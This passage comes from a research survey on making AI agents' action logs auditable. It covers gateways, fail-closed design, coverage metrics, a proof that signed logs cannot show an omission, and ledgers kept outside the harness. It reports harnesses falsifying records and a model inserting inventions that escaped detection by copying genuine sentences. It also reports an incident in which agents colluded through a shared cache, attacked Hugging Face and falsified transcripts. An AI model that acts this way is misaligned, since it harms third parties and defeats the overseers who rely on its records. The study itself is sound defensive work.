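- *Restrict the network.* The agent runs on an internal network whose only exit is the gateway, without access to the host machine's files.
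- *Withhold the credentials.* The gateway keeps all the passwords and keys, and the agent refers to them by name. The gateway inserts the bank password only after it has allowed the payment.

With the last remedy, the agent can still try to contact the bank directly, but the bank will reject the request because the agent has no password. The gateway also has to forward the call itself, so it can record the request it actually sent.

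Withholding credentials from the agent and restricting its network access work best together. An agent without credentials can still take actions that need none, such as sending a customer's data to a public website. Restricting the network covers these actions but may not stop the agent from using a site that the company allows for another purpose. With both in place, the gateway's log depends much less on the agent's cooperation, although the company still has to configure the network and credentials correctly.

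### When the gateway fails

If its disk is full when the payment request arrives, a gateway that *fails open* sends the payment without recording it, while one that *fails closed* rejects the request, and the supplier has to wait for the money.

An intruder who overloads the gateway could act without leaving records if it fails open, or stop the company's payments if it fails closed. Only failing closed keeps the log complete. A company could set the gateway to fail closed for payments and open for mailbox searches, but it could then claim a complete log only for payments.

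Son's gateway denies all calls if the language model that judges them is unavailable. Its records have less protection because they first go into a memory buffer that holds about 30,000 entries. A crash could erase unsaved records of actions that had already happened. The gateway also starts a new hash chain after every restart, so someone could delete the whole chain from one period without breaking a link in any other. Son leaves a continuous chain for future work because it would add a millisecond to each decision.

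A gateway can avoid losing requests by saving an intent record before it forwards each call and a completion record afterwards. AgentSight can't do this because it only observes, and the agent keeps running if it stops. A component that intercepts actions, as *AgentBouncer* does, could hold each action until its record is saved.

If a gateway fails open, actions pass through unrecorded during an outage, and the log can look as if the agent did nothing. Signing an entry at regular intervals even when there are no actions, similar to CloudTrail's empty digests, would let a verifier distinguish an outage from inactivity.

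### Action Coverage Rate and Record Fidelity

*Auditable Agents* defines two measures of how much a log contains. *Action Coverage Rate* (ACR) is the share of relevant actions that have left any trace in the log:

ACR = number of relevant actions with at least one recorded field / number of relevant actions

*Record Fidelity* (RF) measures how much the log contains about the actions it covers. If C is the set of covered actions, F_i the fields needed to reconstruct action i, and R_i the fields the log preserves for it, then

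RF = (1 / |C|) × Σ |F_i ∩ R_i| / |F_i|

where the sum runs over the actions in C.

Suppose all eight invoice calls are relevant, and reconstructing each one requires four fields: the tool, the arguments, the result and the time. The company's gateway treats the calls in three ways:

| Calls | Treatment | Fields recorded |
|---|---|---|
| r0, r1, r2, r4 | The gateway allows the call, and the harness makes it | 3 of 4, no result |
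| r5, r7 | The gateway forwards the call | 4 of 4 |
| r3, r6 | The harness acts without the gateway | None |

The gateway's log covers six of the eight calls, so ACR = 6/8 = 75%. For those six, RF = (4 × 3/4 + 2 × 1) / 6 = 83%.

The two measures can move in opposite directions. If the gateway also lost its record of r0, ACR would fall to 62.5%, but RF would rise to 85% because r0 was one of the less detailed records. If all eight calls went through Amazon's AgentCore gateway with CloudTrail data events switched on, ACR would be 100%, but RF would be only 50% because CloudTrail redacts the arguments and results.

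Neither measure reflects how important an action or field is. Losing the payment record lowers ACR by as much as losing the mailbox search record. *Auditable Agents* also proves that if a rule depends on a field that none of the relevant records contain, nobody can decide from the log whether the agent followed the rule. The CloudTrail record would cover every call but would not show whether the company paid the account on the invoice.

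The main difficulty with ACR is establishing the denominator, the total number of actions the agent took. A gateway that counts only the actions it recorded will always score 100%. Developers can measure ACR in a test with a known list of actions, but in a real dispute the verifier needs another source for the total, such as the harness's log or the bank's statement.

### Gaps in coverage

Son gives an unusually specific account of what a gateway misses. An earlier version of his work claimed that the gateway covered all of 123 paths from agents to the system. The revised version lists 59:

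| Type of path | Total | Reach resources without the gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Functions available to sandboxed agents | 18 | 0 |
| MCP tools | 20 | 0 |
| System calls from ordinary programs | 21 | 6 |

The six gaps are about 10% of all the paths. However, only 14 of the 21 system calls touch anything that the gateway governs, and the gaps are 43% of those 14. A company that claims complete coverage should publish a similar list, because a verifier can't assess the claim without knowing which paths it covers.

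Other gaps arise even when every tool call passes through the gateway:

- *Actions inside a tool.* The gateway may record that the agent ran a script but not the files the script changed. An operating-system observer can record those changes.
- *Actions on a provider's machines.* Like the harness, the gateway receives only the provider's description of web searches and code that ran there.
- *Delegated work.* The gateway can record a request to another agent, but it will miss that agent's actions unless they also pass through a gateway.
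- *Changes after the check.* Son notes that a file path can lead to a different file by the time the tool opens it. The gateway would then have recorded the path it checked without showing which file the tool used.

As with an attested harness, a company that keeps a copy of the bank password can still make unrecorded payments from another computer. To prevent this, it could let an independent firm run the gateway and hold the only credential for the account. The company could then make an unrecorded payment only with the firm's help or with a new credential from the bank, and a verifier could ask the bank whether it had issued one.

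## Checking whether a log is complete

A gateway's log covers only the actions that pass through the gateway. Suppose the company shows its auditor a signed log of the eight invoice calls, with checkpoints from an outside witness, and claims the agent paid only invoices a manager had approved. Even if every hash and signature is valid, the agent could have made another payment that nobody logged. Zhao proves that examining the log alone cannot rule this out, so the auditor needs a record that someone else wrote.

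### Two histories with the same log

The proof compares two possible histories of the same day:

- *History 1.* The agent makes the eight calls, including the approved payment of €12,400, and the harness records all of them.
- *History 2.* The agent makes the same eight calls and then a ninth, an unapproved payment of €9,000. The harness writes no record of the ninth call.

Both histories leave the same eight records, byte for byte, so the hashes, signatures and checkpoints are also the same. An auditor who reads only this evidence must reach the same verdict in both cases. The only safe verdict is "undecidable", because "supported" would be wrong in history 2 and "contradicted" would be wrong in history 1.

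Zhao states this as a theorem about a model with four assumptions:

- The audited party, which is the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own records and may sign them. It may omit an action but never records one that it did not take.
- Independent writers, such as a mail gateway, accurately record what passes through them. The audited party can't alter or forge their records.
- If an independent writer records an approval from a signed-in account, the account's holder gave that approval.
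- A complete record contains every event of its kind in the period.

A verdict rule is *sound* if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false. Let E(w) be the evidence the rule uses in history w. If E(w₁) = E(w₂), but the claim is true in w₁ and false in w₂, a sound rule must return "undecidable" for both. So a sound rule can never confirm that no forbidden action occurred if a forbidden action could be added to any history without changing E. Signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints don't help, because they cover only the records that the audited party submitted.

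The same reasoning applies to approvals. Suppose the company's policy requires a manager to approve the exact amount, but the approval server records only that the manager approved "a payment to the supplier". The record would be the same whether the manager saw €12,400 or €1,240, so no sound rule can confirm that the payment met the policy.

Zhao assumes that the audited party never invents actions, but a dishonest operator might. Dropping this assumption doesn't weaken the impossibility result, because an operator with more ways to cheat can still omit a payment. The assumption about independent writers matters more in practice. Zhao counts a server run by another team at the same firm as independent, but that would not satisfy an auditor who suspects the whole firm.

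### Why refuting the claim takes less evidence

Confirming that every payment had approval requires a log of every payment, because a missing payment may have lacked approval. One authenticated payment without approval is enough to refute the claim, even if other payments are missing from the log, provided that the record of approvals is complete.

A complete record is needed to support a claim that something never happened, or to refute a claim that it happened at least once. For example, if a company claims that its agent notified a supplier, the supplier's copy of a single email is enough to support the claim, but an auditor would need a complete record of the agent's messages to refute it.

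### Three emails in the log, four at the gateway

In Zhao's teaching case, an agent emails documents for a firm. Under the firm's policy, a person must approve each email with an attachment before the agent sends it, in a grant that names the recipient and the attachment's hash. The firm claims that all the emails with attachments that the agent sent in March met the policy. Its auditor receives the agent's log, the permission server's list of grants, and the records of the mail gateway, which every external email must pass through.

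For one email, the server recorded the approval at 10:02:11, the agent logged the email at 10:02:14, and the gateway recorded its delivery at 10:02:15. The recipient and attachment hash match in all three records, so this email met the policy.

The auditor then finds that the gateway lists four emails with attachments from the agent's account, while the agent's log has only three. The log is hash-chained and signed, and it passes verification. Three explanations are possible:

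| Explanation | Evidence that could settle it |
|---|---|
| The agent sent the email by a route its log doesn't cover | The gateway's record of which program sent it |
| The log lost the entry, or someone rebuilt the chain without it | An earlier checkpoint held outside the firm |
| A person used the agent's account | The gateway's record of which program sent it |

The permission server has no grant for the fourth email, but Zhao calls that email undecidable because a person may have sent it, in which case the firm's claim about its agent doesn't cover it. To avoid this in future, Zhao recommends that the gateway record which program sends each email. The invoice company would have the same problem if its agent and its accountants shared one login at the bank.

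Another email has no grant in any surviving record, but the firm lost the server's log for that hour when it moved its storage. The missing grant therefore does not show whether the email was authorized, although losing the log is also a fault.

Zhao invented these records to explain the method and did not test it. Zhao suggests testing it by planting known violations in a full set of records, deleting some of the records, re-signing the shortened log, and counting the correct verdicts.

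### Sequence numbers, heartbeats and reconciliation

An auditor can use sequence numbers to detect an action that the harness never logged, if another party assigns the numbers. Suppose the bank numbers every payment from the agent's account and puts the number in its signed confirmation. If the agent's log contains confirmations 118 and 120, the auditor knows that payment 119 is missing. The harness can't hide the gap by renumbering its own records. The bank has to number this account's payments separately and skip no numbers, or harmless gaps will look like omissions.

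If the unlogged payment was the most recent one, the log has no later payment number, so the auditor won't see a gap in the numbering. The bank could cover this case with a heartbeat, a signed statement issued every evening with the time and the latest payment number. If the statement gives 121 and the log ends at 120, the auditor knows that payment 121 is missing. A heartbeat from the operator's own harness is weaker, because it can show that the harness was running but not that it logged everything.

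The auditor cannot learn from either method what payment 119 was for, or whether the logged payments have the right amounts. For that, the auditor has to reconcile the log with the bank's own list of payments in both directions. Checking each payment on the bank's list against the log finds payments that the log omits, and checking each logged payment against the bank's list finds payments that never happened.

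| Bank's list | Agent's log | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| €12,400 | €12,400 | The records agree |
| €9,000 | No record | The agent paid without a record, or someone else used the account |
| No record | €3,100 | The harness invented the payment, or the bank rejected it or has not yet processed it |
| €21,400 | €12,400, same identifier | One of the records is wrong |
| No record | No record | There was no payment, or the company paid from another account |

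The method cannot detect the case in the last row, because an action that neither writer records leaves no difference between the records. The records also need shared identifiers. If the company pays the same supplier €500 twice in a day and logs only one payment, an auditor who checks only for a matching amount would match both payments to the same log entry.

### PeerReview and Accountable Virtual Machines

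*PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a system for networks of computers whose owners do not trust each other. Every computer keeps a secure log of the messages it sends and receives, so if a sender leaves a message out of its log, the recipient's log still contains it. The system guarantees that a fault can eventually be traced to the faulty computer, but only if an honest computer observed the fault's effects. An honest computer can always refute a false accusation.

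In the invoice run, the bank observes the payment in r5, so its record can reveal that r5 is missing from the log. Nobody outside the company observes the agent marking the invoice as paid in r6, so PeerReview's guarantee would not cover that step.

If every computer checked every other, the work would grow with the square of the number of computers. *PeerReview* therefore checks logs at random and assigns witnesses by a fixed mathematical rule, which makes it harder for a dishonest computer to choose witnesses that will protect it. The system has been applied to a network file system, a peer-to-peer system and a system for distributing data to many recipients.

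Some actions have no outside observer. *Accountable Virtual Machines* (Haeberlen, Aditya and colleagues, 2010) uses the example of an online shooting game in which each player's computer keeps its own count of the player's ammunition, so an opponent can't see whether someone has altered it. The proposed solution runs the game in a virtual machine that records enough information for an auditor to check later whether the software behaved as intended, by replaying the recorded inputs through a trusted copy of the game and comparing the results. According to the paper, this works without changes to the program.

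An auditor could check an agent's harness in a similar way, by replaying the recorded replies from the model, the bank and the database. The model's replies have to be the recorded ones because running it again might produce different replies. The harness should produce the same requests and log as before. Replay would cover r3, the comparison of the invoice with the purchase order, which no outside party sees. It would not reveal a payment made from another computer.

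### What agent harnesses record today

Dai and colleagues looked for a second record in sixteen agent frameworks, most of them for coding. None keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the framework. Thirteen have no second record at all, and three have an append-only log that the framework writes itself, one of them with a checksum. Dai and colleagues also looked more closely at how each framework stores its sessions, and found that fourteen either had no durable record or rewrote or deleted it in normal operation.

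A language model made these judgements and had to cite lines of source code for each one. A model from another company also found no qualifying framework. People checked a sample of other judgements from the audit, but not these. The audit covers only published source code, so it leaves out products such as Claude Code. A company can also add an outside log to a framework that lacks one.

To test whether a hash chain would make up for this, Dai and colleagues added one to aider, an open-source coding harness, and then made aider falsify its record. In 14 runs, aider left out a reply from the model. In another 14, it added a paragraph the model never wrote, which claimed that all tests had passed. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs, while a ledger kept outside the harness exposed every falsehood.

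The researchers also found an unplanned omission in SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness that they ran as released. SWE-agent accepts one tool call per reply. If a reply contains more, SWE-agent rejects it and asks for a single call, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. With GPT-5.5 as the model, SWE-agent left out 37 of 412 tool calls, spread across 19 of 28 runs. Of the 37, 21 came from replies with several calls and 14 had an argument that SWE-agent rejects. The researchers could not explain the other two.

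SWE-agent refused at least 35 of these missing calls, so they were requested but never carried out. Their absence would matter little to an investigator who wanted to know what the agent had changed, but it could mislead one who wanted to know what the agent had tried to do. The researchers compared 365 unaltered records with the outside ledger and judged 33 misleading, nearly all of them SWE-agent's.

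### Whether a careful reader can find the gap

Dai and colleagues also tested whether people and language models could detect false records by reading them. In each of 115 records, they removed, changed or invented one item. They revised their method until a strong model could not reliably pick out the altered copy, even when given both versions side by side.

| Reader | Altered records called altered | Unaltered records called altered |
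|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| People, majority of three | 37% | 10% |

In a separate test with the aider records, the researchers asked Claude and DeepSeek whether each record was faithful to the run. Neither could tell records with an omitted reply from honest ones. Claude said that 7 of the 14 records with an omitted reply were unfaithful, but it said the same of 5 of the 13 honest ones. It recognised all 14 invented paragraphs, probably because they described tests for which the record showed no output. These results fit Zhao's argument, since an omission may leave nothing in the text for a reader to notice.

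In 74% to 91% of the original runs, the models still correctly identified the cause of the programming fault that the agent had worked on. However, each model overestimated, by 18 to 55 percentage points, the share of its evidence that came from something other than the agent's own words.

### A ledger outside the harness

To address this problem, Dai and colleagues record the two things a harness must do to run an agent, which are calling the model and acting on the machine. A proxy logs every request to the model and every reply, and a separate program logs the processes that start and the files that change. Each row in the ledger has a sequence number and the hash of the previous row, and an outside authority timestamps the latest row. The database lets the two logging programs add rows but not change or delete them.

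A script then compares the ledger with the harness's record. It reports messages found only in the ledger as omitted from the record, and messages found only in the record as invented or changed. The logging and comparison take about 230 lines of code, plus 15 to 26 lines for each harness's file format.

The researchers tested five harnesses on 14 coding tasks, with models from three companies. In an early test on the runs they had used to develop the method, the script found 98 of 115 alterations. Fifteen of the 17 misses were in SWE-agent's records, where they had run only the check for omissions. The table shows the later tests, in which the script had access to one record at a time, as an auditor would.

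| Test | Omissions found | Changes found | Inventions found | Total | Unaltered records flagged in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second model, five harnesses | 43 of 44 | 28 of 28 | 38 of 43 | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115, later 1 |
| Third model, three harnesses | 29 of 30 | 16 of 17 | 19 of 19 | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Third model, two more harnesses | 21 of 21 | 10 of 12 | 21 of 23 | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

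Most of the 37 false alarms came from a tool's final output. When a run ends, the harness may record this output without sending it back to the model, so the ledger of model traffic does not contain it. The researchers had planned an exception for one file format. After reading the records, they extended it to two more formats and added other exceptions, which left one false alarm. Judging the method by that final count would give it credit for rules written after the researchers had seen the records.

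The results for the third model are stronger evidence because the researchers set all the rules and exceptions before the runs began. The script also flagged all 199 unaltered records when the researchers compared them with the ledger of a different task, so the absence of false alarms was not due to loose rules. However, one total in the last row depends on a later correction. The planned script found only 3 of 8 omissions in the database of one harness, opencode, and found all 8 after the researchers corrected how it read that database.

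### Copied records and other blind spots

An attacker who knew the rules could still exploit them. Dai and colleagues gave a language model the rules, the exceptions and the ledger, and asked it to add one invention to each of 100 records without being detected. It failed in all 65 attempts that used new text but succeeded in all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence, because the script checked only whether the ledger contained the sentence, not how many times.

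The equivalent in a payment log would be to copy the record of a genuine payment so that one payment looks like two. A stricter version of the script, which lets each ledger entry match only one item in the record, caught all 50 attempts in the second round, but it also flagged 2 of 21 unaltered records from the harness cline. Copies also caused the script to miss deleted items when the record still contained another copy. Giving each action a unique identifier would help with both problems.

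Some parts of a record have no counterpart in the ledger. The script does not check the prompts that a harness writes, because nothing outside the harness can confirm them. It also can't check the text of a final tool output. The script missed two alterations in the three-harness test of the third model. In one, the researchers had changed "FAILED" to "PASSED" in a final tool output.

The ledger, which includes a full copy of the record it checks, needs at least 1.08 times as much space as that record. The prototype used 2.78 times as much space as the record because SWE-agent and a related harness rewrite their whole file at every step, and the prototype kept every version. The proxy added a median of about one millisecond to each model call.

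The tasks lasted at most seven minutes and involved only coding, so the ledger never had to record a payment or an email to an outsider. For the invoice agent, the ledger would also need a record of the traffic to the bank, from a gateway or from the bank itself.

### A harness that lies to the model

A ledger of model traffic fails if the harness gives the model the same false information it writes in the record. In a test of this case, a modified harness changed the output of failing tests to a pass before either the model or the record received it. Tests failed in 11 of 14 runs, and the false output entered the ledger in all 11.

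When a program ends, the operating system receives an exit code that shows whether the program succeeded. The other half of the ledger contained the test program's true exit code in all 11 runs. Comparing these codes with the record exposed the lie in every one of those runs and flagged none of 14 honest runs.

More evidence did not always help someone who only read it. In two of the runs, the agent never fixed the fault. Claude reported this correctly from the harness's record alone, but reported both faults as fixed after it was also given the ledger. The mechanical comparison of exit codes still identified the false result.

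An invoice agent's harness could similarly send the model a confirmation that the bank had paid €12,400 when the bank had rejected the payment. Every record of the model's conversation would contain the false confirmation, and only the bank's record would show the rejection.

### The model provider's copies

The ledger protects against a dishonest harness, but Dai and colleagues assume that its operator is honest. The operator owns the database and could remove the restrictions on editing it. To check the ledger against something the operator does not control, the researchers retrieved the model provider's stored copies of all 708 calls in the main test with the third model. Every copy matched the ledger byte for byte, and comparing the harness's record with the provider's copies gave the same results as comparing it with the ledger.

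In the later test with two more harnesses, the provider returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls. These also matched, but the other 158 calls had no outside confirmation. The researchers had retrieved the 708 copies within 24 hours, so an auditor working months later can't assume that a provider still has copies.

For the invoice run, the provider's copies could show that the model asked for a payment of €12,400 and that the harness reported success, but not that the bank paid. If the operator were also the model provider, as in the Hugging Face incident, the copies would be no more independent than the operator's own log.

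### Reconstructing the Hugging Face incident

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows how much investigators can learn from incomplete logs. OpenAI had run agents that were supposed to work in isolation, but many of them exchanged messages through a shared software cache, and some went on to attack Hugging Face. The investigators relied mainly on two sources from OpenAI, a copy of the messages in the cache and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

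They used these to establish that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had taken part in the attack. They could also reconstruct the order of the main events and trace many messages to the agents that wrote and read them.

METR used the cache as a second record to check the transcripts. It drew a random sample of 100 messages and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. It concluded that the agents in its collection were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the main message board. The transcripts covered only a bit over 90% of that activity because many had gaps or ended early.

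A sample of this size can show that most activity is covered, but it says little about rare omissions. If a fraction p of the messages had no matching action, the chance that 100 random messages would include none of them is

(1 − p)^100

This is about 5% if p is 3%, but about 90% if p is 0.1%. An auditor looking for one unrecorded payment among a thousand would therefore have to compare all of them. The check also ran only from messages to transcripts, so it could not reveal actions that left no message in the cache.

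Other questions remained open:

- *When did each action happen?* The transcripts had approximate start and end times but none for individual actions. The investigators estimated these and checked their method against exact times for 20 tool calls.
- *Did the agents communicate elsewhere?* They did, on several other channels. OpenAI estimated that the main message board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages sent through its package system. METR found this plausible but did not check it carefully.
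- *Did anyone alter the messages?* METR saw agents try to edit or delete messages but never succeed. OpenAI made the copy on 20 July, however, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held the messages. METR thinks significant changes are unlikely but can't rule them out.
- *Are the transcripts accurate?* METR estimates that agents had falsified about 7% of them in places, on a small scale in the cases it found.

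The investigators relied on OpenAI for the transcripts. OpenAI selected them by searching for particular text and attested that it had not redacted them. METR noticed no sign of redaction. Hugging Face's server logs would have been a separate source for the attack, kept by a company with no control over the agents and no reason to protect OpenAI.

The transcripts were also too long for people to read in full. The investigators gave much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5% of the agents in the incident. These analysis agents made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and METR could not rule out that some of the agents' reports were deliberately misleading.
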